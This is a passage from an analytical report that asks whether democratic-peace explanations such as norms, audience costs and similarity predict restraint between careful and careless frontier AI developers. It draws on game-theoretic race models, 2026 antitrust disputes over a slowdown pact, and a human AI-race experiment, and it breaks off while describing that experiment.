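Maoz and Russett also tested a second explanation, based on institutions. A democratic leader who wants a war has to win over the legislature, the civil service, important interest groups and the public, which takes time. When both sides are slow, diplomats have a chance to find a settlement before either is ready to fight. An autocrat can move quickly, which creates an emergency in which the democracy's leaders can skip the usual steps. The restraint is therefore dyadic, even though the democracy's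 institutions are the same whoever the opponent is.

The two explanations make different predictions. If norms matter most, older democracies should be more peaceful towards each other than new ones, because norms take time to develop. If institutions matter most, age should make no difference, but a prime minister who depends on a coalition should be more restrained than a president. Maoz and Russett found support for both explanations, but the support for norms was more consistent.

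A developer would need a body with the power to delay a release, such as a board, a safety committee or an outside auditor. Its restraint would be dyadic if managers could shorten the tests when a competitor was about to launch, because the checks would then bind only when rivals were slow. Without that exception, the checks would apply whoever the rival was, and the restraint would be monadic. An outsider can look for such an exception in a company's written policy, which makes this explanation easier to examine than the one about norms.

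In a crisis between states, though, delay is useful because it leaves time for the talks that prevent war. Two slow developers may have nothing to negotiate. Their delay is itself the restraint, and it lasts only as long as both companies' checks do.

### Promises that are costly to break

Other explanations start from the difficulty of believing a rival's promises. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis as a contest in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down loses standing at home, a loss Fearon calls an audience cost, and it grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. Because a bluffer has more and more to lose, a leader who keeps escalating in public shows that the threat is serious. Fearon suggests that democracies, where audiences are stronger, can make their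 intentions clearer to other states. Two democracies may then have less reason to fear that each other's defensive preparations are the start of an attack.

In *Reliable Partners*, Lipson applies a similar idea to agreements. He argues that constitutional democracies have a "contracting advantage", meaning they are unusually good at making lasting bargains with one another. A democracy considering breaking an agreement has to debate the matter openly, which gives its partner a warning and time to protect itself.

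The pattern is partly monadic and partly dyadic. An open state can convince anyone that it means what it says, but it can rely only on partners that are also open. When restraint rests on an agreement, it is dyadic because both sides have to be reliable.

A warning limits what a trusting partner can lose. Suppose two developers agree to hold back their new models for six months, and after one month one of them changes its mind. If the other finds out at once, it has lost a month. If it finds out only when the rival's model goes on sale in the fourth month, it has lost four. To get the benefit that Lipson describes, developers would have to let each other see training runs and release plans, which they normally treat as trade secrets. (Formal models of AI races examine when it helps to see a rival's progress.)

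Developers would also need an audience that punishes broken promises. Political scientists who searched crises since 1945 for audience costs found hardly any clear cases, partly because leaders avoid making unambiguous threats and partly because the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. Both problems are likely to be worse for developers. A company can word its safety commitments loosely, and most of its customers care more about the model's quality than about whether its release met those commitments. Audience costs can also work against restraint. In Fearon's model they make a democracy less likely to back down, and investors who were promised a model by the summer will penalize a chief executive for delaying it.

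### Leaders who pick fights they can win

Two democracies might also keep the peace without trust. In *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999) assume that leaders want to stay in office. A democratic leader needs the support of a large group and keeps it by succeeding. Such a leader starts only wars that look winnable, and puts extra resources into a war once it has begun. Two democracies therefore each face an opponent that would fight hard, so neither attacks.

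This explanation predicts dyadic restraint between democracies and no restraint towards weak opponents. It fits the colonial record better than a norms-based explanation does. Rosato counts liberal democracies in 66 of the 108 colonial and imperial wars on a standard list for 1815 to 1975, and argues that few of these had anything to do with self-defence or human rights.

He is not persuaded by the assumption about leaders, however. In his data, three of the four democratic leaders who lost a war also lost office, compared with 31 of 89 autocrats. But none of the four were imprisoned, exiled or killed by their own countrymen, while 26 of the autocrats were. An autocrat seems to have at least as much reason to fear defeat as a democratic leader. Slantchev, Alexandrova and Gartzke (2005), in *Probabilistic Causality, Selection Bias, and the Logic of the Democratic Peace*, reply that the theory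 predicts very few democratic losers, since leaders who expect to lose will not fight. They may be right, but both sides are still drawing conclusions from only four democratic leaders.

If this explanation held for AI developers, their restraint would depend on how strong and determined the rival is. A rival's carefulness would matter only if careful companies were also the hardest to beat. The theory links the two traits in democracies, because depending on supporters makes leaders both choosy about which wars to fight and likely to fight hard. Nobody has shown a similar link for AI companies, and a careful developer could easily be short of money or computing power.

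A state that decides not to start a war usually keeps what it has, but a developer that decides not to race may lose customers and staff. The fear of being replaced that makes a democratic leader hold back could therefore lead a chief executive to race.

### Similarity of any kind

The explanations so far barely cover why two autocracies should get on well, though the last section's evidence suggests they often do. Gartzke and Weisiger review studies of this "autocratic peace". One found fewer conflicts between autocracies of the same kind, such as two military juntas or two single-party states. D. Scott Bennett found the effect only among states with consistently autocratic institutions. Another study, which classified autocracies differently, found no effect.

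The historian Spencer Weart made the broadest case that similarity encourages restraint in 1998. He looked at conflicts from ancient Greece onwards and counted any with at least 200 deaths in organised battle as a war. He found no wars between well-established democracies. He found only one clear war between oligarchies, which he defined as states where an elite shares power by voting and most people are excluded. It was a battle between Bern and Lucerne in 1656. Wars between democracies and oligarchies were common. He attributes this pattern to people treating members of their own group better than outsiders. Citizens of a democracy see other democracies as part of their group, and members of an oligarchic elite see other elites the same way.

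Weart's result depends partly on what he counts as well established. He requires a state to have tolerated dissent for at least three years, which excludes France's attack on the Roman Republic in 1849, among other awkward cases. Still, similarity has an advantage over norms because it explains both the high rate of conflict between democracies and autocracies and the low rate between autocracies. It explains wars less well, since they are much rarer between democracies than between autocracies.

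If similarity were the cause among developers, two careless companies would also show restraint towards each other, and being careful would have no special effect. That seems unlikely, because companies that resemble each other tend to sell to the same customers and recruit the same engineers, which gives them more to compete for. Gartzke and Weisiger's argument about common threats is more plausible here. One of their examples is that American railways colluded more as other forms of transport appeared. On this view, two developers would be most likely to cooperate when a very different third developer threatened both of them, and would compete again once the threat had passed.

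*Built to last*, a reply to Gartzke and Weisiger, disputes their evidence for this among states, reporting errors and instability in their tests. Its corrected analyses indicate that a strong community of democracies reduces violence, and that joint democracy still makes a pair of states more peaceful.

### How much of Rosato's criticism survives

Rosato accepts that democracies rarely fight each other. He argues that each explanation for this relies on an intermediate effect of democracy, such as trust, that leads to peace. If the historical record shows democracies behaving without trust toward each other, something else must explain the peace.

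Slantchev and colleagues object that Rosato treats tendencies as if they were strict rules. They imagine 500 crises in which democracies signal their intentions credibly only 10% of the time. Rosato would reject the explanation because of the other 90%, but it would still account for 50 crises. They also think some of his examples support the theories he attacks. One is the 1967 war between Egypt and Israel, before which the Egyptian president could not tell what Israel intended because its noisy domestic politics obscured the signals. But if clear signals prevent wars, the wars that occur should mostly be ones in which the signals failed. Kinsella (2005), in *No Rest for the Democratic Peace*, adds that Rosato overlooks the dyadic logic of the theory, since a democracy's treatment of a colony is poor evidence about how it treats another democracy.

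In *Explaining the Democratic Peace*, Rosato (2005) maintains that none of this casts serious doubt on his argument. His original article had already answered the point about colonies. Democracies are supposed to trust each other because they know other democracies use force only for good reasons, and a long record of conquest would undermine that trust.

Slantchev and colleagues have the stronger argument about method, since a list of exceptions cannot refute a tendency. But their defence helps much less for AI developers. A cause that decides one case in ten can produce a clear pattern across thousands of pairs of states. Six developers form only fifteen pairs, so the same cause would decide one or two of them, and it would be hard to predict which.

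Rosato's own explanation is that American power, exercised mainly through NATO, keeps the peace among democracies. Slantchev and colleagues report that adding NATO membership to the standard statistical models does not change the effect of democracy, and they point to peaceful neighbours outside the alliance, such as Austria and Switzerland. The equivalent for developers would be a government strong enough to restrain all of them. Their restraint would then depend on neither their own character nor their rivals'.

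### Racing has no single target

All these explanations concern decisions aimed at a particular rival, such as a government's decision to fight one neighbour while staying at peace with another. A developer's training speed affects every rival at once, so the developer cannot train a model quickly against one company and slowly against another. The closest military equivalent is the overall size of a state's armed forces, which can alarm all of its neighbours.

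The dyadic claim can mean several things when a developer has many rivals but only one release date. Suppose a careful developer would spend two extra months on testing if its rival were careful, and no extra time if its rival were careless. It has five rivals, two of them careful. It could take no extra time because some rivals are careless, in which case its restraint would depend on the whole field being careful. It could consider only its closest competitor. Or it could give each rival equal weight and take two-fifths of two months, or about 24 days.

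A developer's release date is the same for all its rivals. A researcher who compared its conduct towards careful and careless rivals on that release would therefore find no difference, even if the developer's reasoning had been entirely dyadic. The dyadic claim can still apply to the pace of training, but only as a claim about the mix of rivals or the closest one. Evidence for it would come from changes over time, such as a developer spending longer on testing when its nearest competitor is careful and less time when a careless company catches up.

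Some acts do have a single target, and these are closer to the conduct that researchers study among states.

| Act | Can a developer aim it at one rival? | Who feels the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's models for safety | Yes | Mainly the two companies |
| Sharing safety findings in private | Yes | Mainly the two companies |
| Hiring away a rival's researchers | Yes | Mainly that rival |
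| Delaying a release if one rival does the same | The offer, but not the delay | Every rival |
| Timing a launch to upstage a competitor | The timing, but not the product | Every rival |
| Total computing power used for training | No | Every rival |
| Pace of training | No | Every rival |

Joint tests, private sharing and hiring raids are the best places to look for a purely dyadic pattern, because a developer can treat one rival well and another badly at the same time. But these activities have little direct effect on how fast AI advances. Two companies could test each other's models every month, avoid hiring each other's staff, and still train as fast as they can.

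A matched delay is partly dyadic, because one developer can make its delay depend on what a particular rival does, as a state can in a treaty with one neighbour. But once the two companies have delayed, every other developer has more time to catch up or pull ahead. The two companies bear the whole burden of the bargain, while a careless third company gets part of the benefit.

### When restraint in a pair slows the frontier

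The frontier moves when the first developer reaches a new level of capability, so its timing depends on whichever developer is fastest. Suppose company A would reach the next level in month 10, B in month 11 and C in month 12. A and B agree to delay by six months, which moves them to months 16 and 17. If C carries on as before, the new level arrives in month 12, only two months later than without the agreement.

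The result depends on where C starts and whether it follows the other two. The table assumes that C delays by three months if it follows.

| C's original date | Does C follow? | New level arrives | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | No | Month 12 | 2 months |
| Month 12 | Yes | Month 15 | 5 months |
| Month 9 | No | Month 9 | None |
| Month 9 | Yes | Month 12 | 3 months |

When the pair leads and no outsider slows down with them, the time gained is the shorter of the delay and the pair's lead over the nearest outsider. Two companies with a two-month lead cannot gain more than two months, however long they wait. When an outsider leads, the pair gains no time unless the outsider slows down too. It is plausible that outsiders would slow down partway, since rivals do so in Gan's model when one laboratory slows. But an outsider might also speed up when it sees a chance to take the lead.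 How a third rival responds is one of the main questions for formal models of races.

The distinction was relevant in September 2026, when leading American laboratories said they favoured a slower pace. Cheng (2026) observed in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

Restraint can still be worth having even if it does not slow the frontier, because A and B would each get six more months to test their own models, making a disaster caused by either less likely. But if C is careless, the agreement also puts it in the lead. Two neighbouring states that stay at peace, by contrast, have avoided a war with each other whatever a third country does.

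### Few developers, quick to change

A government deals with well over a hundred other states and cannot study them all closely, so it helps to know whether a country is a democracy. The head of a frontier developer has perhaps five or ten serious rivals, has probably met the people who run them, and may have worked with some of them. Because so much is known about each rival, its own record and the personal relations between leaders could easily matter more than whether it belongs to the careful group. Restraint could then vary from pair to pair in ways that don't match the division between careful and careless developers, and neither the monadic nor the dyadic claim would describe it well.

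Having few developers also makes agreement easier to negotiate, because six companies can meet in one room and the world's governments cannot. But each company is a large part of the field, so one that refuses to join can undo much of what the others achieve.

Developers can also change much faster than states. Maoz and Russett argue that other governments trust a new democracy less because it has had little practice settling conflicts by compromise and might not keep to that norm. Weart's three-year rule reflects a similar belief that a political culture needs time to affect foreign policy. An AI company can replace its chief executive, rewrite its safety policy or break up its safety team within months, and several safety policies have already changed. Few developers could show three years of steady conduct under the same leaders and rules.

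If, to take an invented figure, a careful developer has a 10% chance of ceasing to be careful in any quarter, it has a 43% chance of staying careful for two years. If two such developers change independently, the chance that both stay careful for two years is about 19%. A company considering a long bargain would therefore have good reason to doubt that its partner will still be careful at the end of it. Short, renewable agreements with regular inspection would suit such conditions better than a lasting settlement of the kind Lipson describes.

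Fast change can also help. Democracy took many decades to spread to a large share of the world's states, but a careless developer could adopt strict testing within a year if a new owner or a serious accident pushed it to.

### Competition law

States can lawfully agree to limit their weapons, usually by treaty, but companies that agree to limit what they produce may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. European Union law has a similar ban that expressly covers agreements to limit technical development. It allows exceptions for agreements that benefit consumers enough. A safety motive does not automatically make an agreement lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, rejecting its argument that competing on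 price would lead to unsafe work.

This became a practical problem for AI developers in the autumn of 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Just over a week later, ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that consumers were suing those four companies over an alleged agreement to slow AI down. (SpaceXAI is the AI division of SpaceX.) The alleged victims include paying subscribers. In Kant's argument, citizens restrain their rulers because they would bear the burdens of a war, but these customers say the restraint comes at their expense.

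The complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). These include Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and one by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his company would not wait for one. These are allegations, and similar public statements do not prove that the companies made an agreement. But the case shows a problem for any explanation based on openness. A developer has to state its intentions publicly for rivals to believe them, and a plaintiff can then quote the statement as evidence of a conspiracy.

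Legal opinion was still divided in mid-November. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a forum organised by the main American business lobby, asked contributors whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needs special protection. One position on offer was that no exemption is necessary, because existing principles can identify genuine and narrowly drawn safety cooperation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose a different way to organise safety talks. A writer for the legal publication Lawfare, however, argues that uncertainty about the law discourages laboratories from working together on safety, whether or not the risk of prosecution is real. Another Lawfare article sets out proposals for safe harbours, which are rules that protect specified kinds of cooperation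 from legal action.

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Joint tests and the exchange of safety findings are the easiest to defend because they leave each company free to sell what it likes. An agreement to delay a model or cap computing power is much harder to defend because it directly reduces what customers can buy. Even agreements about hiring can be unlawful. In 2010 the US Department of Justice took action against six technology companies, including Google and Apple, over agreements not to approach each other's employees.

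American law generally leaves a company free to slow down by itself, so monadic restraint raises no such problem. Two companies may also each slow down after watching the other, as long as they have not agreed to do so. This dyadic restraint is fragile because the companies cannot settle how long it will last, inspect each other's work, or arrange to give notice before ending it. They would lack most of what makes agreements between democracies reliable in Lipson's account.

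A company can also publish the conditions under which it would hold back. Lawfare quotes a leading developer that expects to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" in a way that outsiders could verify. The developer made this statement alone, so it is not an agreement. But if several rivals published matching conditions and then acted on them, a plaintiff could argue that they had agreed to hold back. A government could remove that legal risk by ordering the slowdown, since companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. Such an order would normally cover careful and careless developers alike, so their restraint would no longer depend on who the rival was.

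## What do models and experiments of AI races predict about pairs?

A developer may have several reasons to hold back and several to race, and a small game helps show which will prevail. Two developers each choose once, at the same time, whether to hold back or race. For now, the game ignores that real developers set one pace against all their rivals. The payoffs are invented, and each developer prefers a higher one.

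| The developer | Its rival | Payoff if the developer is careful | Payoff if it is less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 4 | 4 |
| Races | Holds back | 3 | 5 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

The two types of developer differ only in their payoff from winning alone, which is 3 for a careful developer and 5 for a less careful one. Both types get 4 from shared restraint, so the careful developer prefers restraint and the less careful one prefers winning. The less careful developer always races, because racing gets it 5 instead of 4 if its rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races.

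The careful developer's best choice depends on the probability p that its rival holds back. On average, holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ p + 2, which means p is at least 2/3.

Two less careful developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both held back. Two careful developers are in a trust dilemma, in which each wants to hold back as long as the other does. Writers on AI have used both descriptions. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) discusses collective action problems between AI companies and quotes a definition under which each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which is about states, cites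 later arguments that the race is a trust dilemma because racing makes great-power conflict and loss of control more likely. Both descriptions can be right if some developers are more careful than others.

### Visible and hidden character

If each developer can see the other's type, the game produces the dyadic pattern. A careful developer knows that a less careful rival will race, so it races too and gets 2 instead of 0. Two careful developers can both hold back and get 4. Mixed pairs therefore race as much as pairs with no careful member.

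Two careful developers can still end up racing, because each does better by racing if it expects the other to race. To avoid this, each also needs a reason to expect restraint from the other, such as a record of it.

Now suppose that each developer knows only its own type, and that 60% of developers are careful. Even if every careful rival would hold back, the chance of meeting one is 60%, below the 2/3 that restraint requires. Every careful developer therefore races, even when paired with another careful one. If 80% of developers are careful, restraint becomes possible, but only if a careful developer expects at least five in six of the other careful ones to hold back.

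Inspection can restore restraint if it is accurate enough. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and a public audit passes 90% of the careful ones and 30% of the rest. A developer that passes is careful with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%, so two careful developers that both pass can hold back. If the audit passes half of the less careful developers, the probability falls to 64% and both race. Publishing the results also increases confidence. If the better audit shows each developer only its rival's result, a careful developer must allow for a 10% chance that it failed and its rival knows. Its confidence that a rival that passed will hold back drops to 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5%, which is barely enough for it to hold back too.

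In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model doubt about a rival more fully. Two firms improve a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances, and each can stop for good. Each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, rather than an ordinary firm that could choose to. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms would have been willing to stop. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no firm can improve on by changing only its own.) At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two ordinary firms are unlikely to race forever, and doubling the odds that the rival is ordinary cuts the probability that they do to roughly a quarter of what it was.

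They also find that more transparency can make stopping riskier before it makes it safer. A firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped is tempted to keep racing until it sees the rival stop, and a firm that expects this is less willing to stop first. Stopping becomes safe again only when detection is very fast. A partial improvement in monitoring could therefore weaken a trust-based understanding between two developers.

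### When a careful developer holds back alone

The dyadic pattern depends on how badly a careful developer does when it holds back and its rival races. If that payoff rises from 0 to 2.5, the careful developer does better by holding back whether its rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2.5 against 2). It then holds back against every rival, which is the monadic pattern. In a mixed pair, only data on directed pairs would show this.

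One pattern changes gradually into the other. The careful developer holds back only if it thinks its rival will hold back with a probability of at least (2 − s) / (3 − s), where s is the payoff from holding back alone.

| Payoff from holding back alone | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 or more | None |

In every row the developer has the same preference for shared restraint over winning. The rows differ in how much it loses if it is left behind, which depends on things like its cash reserves and whether its customers will pay for safety. The same company could therefore restrain itself with every rival while it is rich, but only with careful rivals once money is short. Classifying developers by how much they care about safety would miss this shift.

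### A third developer that always races

Suppose A and B are careful and know this about each other, but a third developer, C, always races. If A and B hold back, C gets ahead, and each of them receives 4 − c instead of 4, where c is the loss from falling behind C. If A or B races, it keeps up with C, so assume for simplicity that the payoffs from racing stay the same. Holding back is now worth (4 − c)p, so A and B each need to think that the other will hold back with probability at least 2 / (3 − c).

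A loss of 0.5 raises the required confidence from 67% to 80%. With a loss above 1, restraint fails even if each is certain of the other, because shared restraint is now worth less than the 3 from racing while the other holds back. (If C's racing also made racing less rewarding for A and B, they could bear a larger loss.)

The loss depends on how far ahead C gets. In the earlier example, A, B and C would reach the next level of capability in months 10, 11 and 12. Suppose a developer loses 0.3 for each month it finishes behind C. If A and B delay by six months, A arrives four months after C and B five months after it. They lose 1.2 and 1.5, so the bargain fails. If they delay by four months, they lose 0.6 and 0.9, and restraint is possible, but A has to be 83% sure that B will keep the bargain, and B has to be 95% sure that A will. The slower member of the pair is harder to keep in the bargain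 because it ends up further behind C.

Two careful developers can therefore both hold back while any outsider is far behind, and a short delay is easier to sustain than a long one. When an outsider is close, they will hold back only if it does too. An observer would then see restraint that depends on the whole field, even though the pair's preferences had not changed.

### Pacing between two identical firms

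The game above has a single move, as do some early models of AI races. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, developers choose once how much safety to give up for speed, so they cannot respond to what rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the September 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, lets two firms change speed at any moment.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and in society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than racing. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can strike at any time, at a rate (the hazard) that tends to rise with the gap between the two. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit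 grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a lower rate β as its rival's rises.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour:

- In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed.
- In the pacing profile, two firms that are level race up to the safety threshold and then move along with it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up. If they are too far above it, they race, because waiting would take too long. A firm that is behind races until it draws level, and the leader decides when to stop and wait for it.

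In the pacing profile, the follower develops at full speed while it catches up, and the leader tolerates this. A company that is moving fast may therefore be keeping to a shared understanding, and an observer who counted the follower as a defector would be mistaken.

Which profile can last depends on the hazard. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the dividing lines are at hazards of 0.5 and 1.

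| Hazard in the example | Can both firms pace? | Can both firms race forever? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Not permanently | Yes |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | Yes | No |

(The hazard here is an average that Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, because the actual hazard can rise during a race.)

The lower line comes from comparing two firms that pace with two that race. Pacing firms gain less from their own capability but also lose less to each other's, so pacing reduces each firm's profit by a net (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5. If the hazard is lower than that, avoiding it is not worth the lost profit. Either firm can secure the payoff from mutual racing whatever its rival does, so no understanding between the firms could hold it to a lower payoff.

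The upper line marks the hazard above which a leader does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival always races. A leader that slows down gives up all the growth from its own capability and gets nothing in return from its rival, so the sacrifice is (1 − g)α, or 1.

The regions resemble the versions of the simple game. At a low hazard, no firm holds back. In the middle region, a firm paces if it expects its rival to respond in kind and races if it expects its rival to race regardless. At a high hazard, a firm's restraint no longer depends on its rival's. When the hazard is 0.9, two level firms on the safety threshold each get 0.40 from pacing and 0.345 from racing, measured against their initial profit. But in another case with the same hazard, a leader whose rival is committed to racing would get 0.3396 from slowing down and 0.3448 from racing straight away, a tiny difference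 that is enough to keep it racing.

In this model, even when the hazard is high, the leader keeps racing if capability is already far above the safety threshold, because a pause long enough for safety to catch up would cost too much profit and leave both firms exposed to danger in the meantime. Two developers are more likely to pace if they begin early. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms also make pacing easier to sustain.

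The two firms in this model have identical preferences, so all of the restraint comes from the level of risk, the firms' positions, and what they can see and expect of each other. This complicates both the monadic and the dyadic claims. A researcher who saw one pair of real developers pacing and another racing might attribute the difference to the first pair's character, when in fact that pair was closer to the safety threshold.

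Fudenberg and Koh's model could include a developer's character through a point they mention only in a footnote. Their firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted some of society's losses. A careful developer might be one that counts those losses. It would act as if the hazard were higher than a careless developer thinks, so the same situation could put the careful developer in the middle region and a careless rival in the lowest. That pair would probably race, while two careful developers could pace, which is again the dyadic pattern. At a still higher hazard, the careful developer would slow down whoever its rival was. This extension is a plausible reading of the model, but nobody has worked it out formally.

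### Hidden capabilities

Developers usually have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag between developing a capability and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces then builds a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − g. If g is one half and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but it cannot undo the lead.

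Pacing fails at every lag below the lower line and survives every lag above the upper one. Between them, if the hazard is bounded, pacing survives only up to a certain lag. With a constant hazard above the threshold and the example's other values, the formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.09 units of time for a hazard of 0.6, 0.35 for 0.8 and 0.61 for 0.9. The units are abstract, so only the relative sizes of these lags are meaningful. The less dangerous both firms think the technology is, the more quickly each must be able to see what the other is doing.

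Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. The evaluator would report on the pace of work, whereas the audit in the simple game reported on the type of company. Two developers might need both, because a careful partner can still be tempted by a lead that nobody would notice for a year.

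### Warnings that speed up a rival

A developer can show that it takes danger seriously by publishing what its safety tests find. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models how this can backfire. In the model, a laboratory finds evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning lets outsiders protect themselves, for example by repairing vulnerable software. But more advanced laboratories find such dangers more often, so the warning also gives a rival reason to suspect that it is falling behind. The rival then decides whether to speed up, weighing the proof of danger against that suspicion.

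Advanced laboratories have more to lose if a rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often. A warning is therefore a weaker sign of progress, and under many conditions the rival speeds up after only some warnings.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and that a rival speeds up only if it thinks the chance that it faces an advanced laboratory is at least 50%. The rival's acceleration lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 2 and any other laboratory's by 1, while issuing a warning raises a laboratory's payoff by 1, before the cost of preparing it. Ding's formula then gives a 25% chance that a warning makes the rival speed up. If a government subsidy doubles the benefit of warning, laboratories issue twice as many warnings and the chance rises to 50%, so rivals speed up four times as often. The mix of laboratories issuing warnings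 stays the same, so an observer who studied only the published warnings would not notice that rivals had become more likely to speed up in response.

Ding's formula can be used to compare careful rivals with careless ones, though Ding does not do so. A rival that expects to lose more in an accident needs stronger evidence that it is behind before it speeds up. If the requirement in the example rose from 50% to 60%, no warning would cause the rival to speed up. A careful developer could therefore be open with a careful rival but have good reason to keep quiet around a careless one, which is a dyadic pattern in disclosure.

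A public warning reaches every rival, though. Ding finds that adding a confidential way to report dangers can sharply reduce how often each public warning causes a rival to speed up. Warnings can still be worth having even when they cause some extra racing. If a laboratory's only reason to publish a warning is to make a shared accident less likely, it will publish only when the protection outweighs the extra racing, so voluntary warnings lower the overall risk. That is no longer assured if warnings are subsidized, because the laboratory then has another reason to publish.

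### More developers, and restraint by one

The models described so far have two players, except for the three-developer version of the simple game. Gan allows any number of laboratories, each of which chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI models more capable.

Gan measures the incentive to race by how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a laboratory will accept it. With three laboratories, a common rule that serves their joint interest would require a reduction of 0.25%, while a laboratory that chooses for itself requires 8.3%. Most of the difference (7.5 percentage points) comes from the commercial prize, which favours early arrival, and the rest from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger it creates.

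| Laboratories | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The period is the one between the two AI milestones described earlier. Two laboratories race much less than three, which suggests that a pair is an easier setting for restraint than a larger field. But these figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same however many laboratories there are. If each laboratory instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, adding more need not make each one race harder, although the total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculates. (Gan notes that a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and two colleagues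 also found that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed.)

Restraint by one laboratory has a limited effect. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement from applying the rule to all three. If the one laboratory instead cuts its share only to 10%, its rivals cut theirs to 46%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 68%.

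When one developer slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Gan shows that, for small changes near an even race, they slow down only if the prize is large enough compared with what a surviving developer is worth without it, and otherwise speed up. Any prize is large enough when there are two developers, but it has to be more than three times that value when there are three, and more than eight times when there are four. A careful developer's restraint could therefore lead a single rival to slow down but several rivals to speed up, even if the developers had the same character in both cases.

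Many of the numbers depend on values that Gan assumed or chose to make the model match a scenario. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the 50% research share are all inputs, and Gan sets the importance of the prize so that laboratories choose the 50% share. The 69 months is a result that depends on those inputs. If the racing period lasts 36 months, the common rule takes 84. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 percentage points in the main case. In that case, the prize accounts for less than half of the gap between racing and the rule, averaged over two ways of calculating its share. With a racing period shorter than about 13 months, or a chance of catastrophe below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed research share.

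The finding that competing laboratories go faster than they would under a common rule is less sensitive. It requires only that an extra month of delay become more valuable as research speeds up, which is true in the main calibration but not in every variant.

Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether voluntary restraint can last. In Gan's model, a shared pledge would collapse because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. The laboratories choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks its word. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch and respond to each other, and both can hold back indefinitely because each knows that the other will race if it does. Real developers watch each other, so Gan is probably too pessimistic about pairs. For a field of five or six, the larger model is the better guide to how much one company's restraint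 achieves, and it gives little reason for optimism.

### People in an AI race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tests how people behave in such a race. Players recruited online were paired at random, and each acted for a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. A player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level.

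Choosing Unsafe also put a player's own earnings at risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

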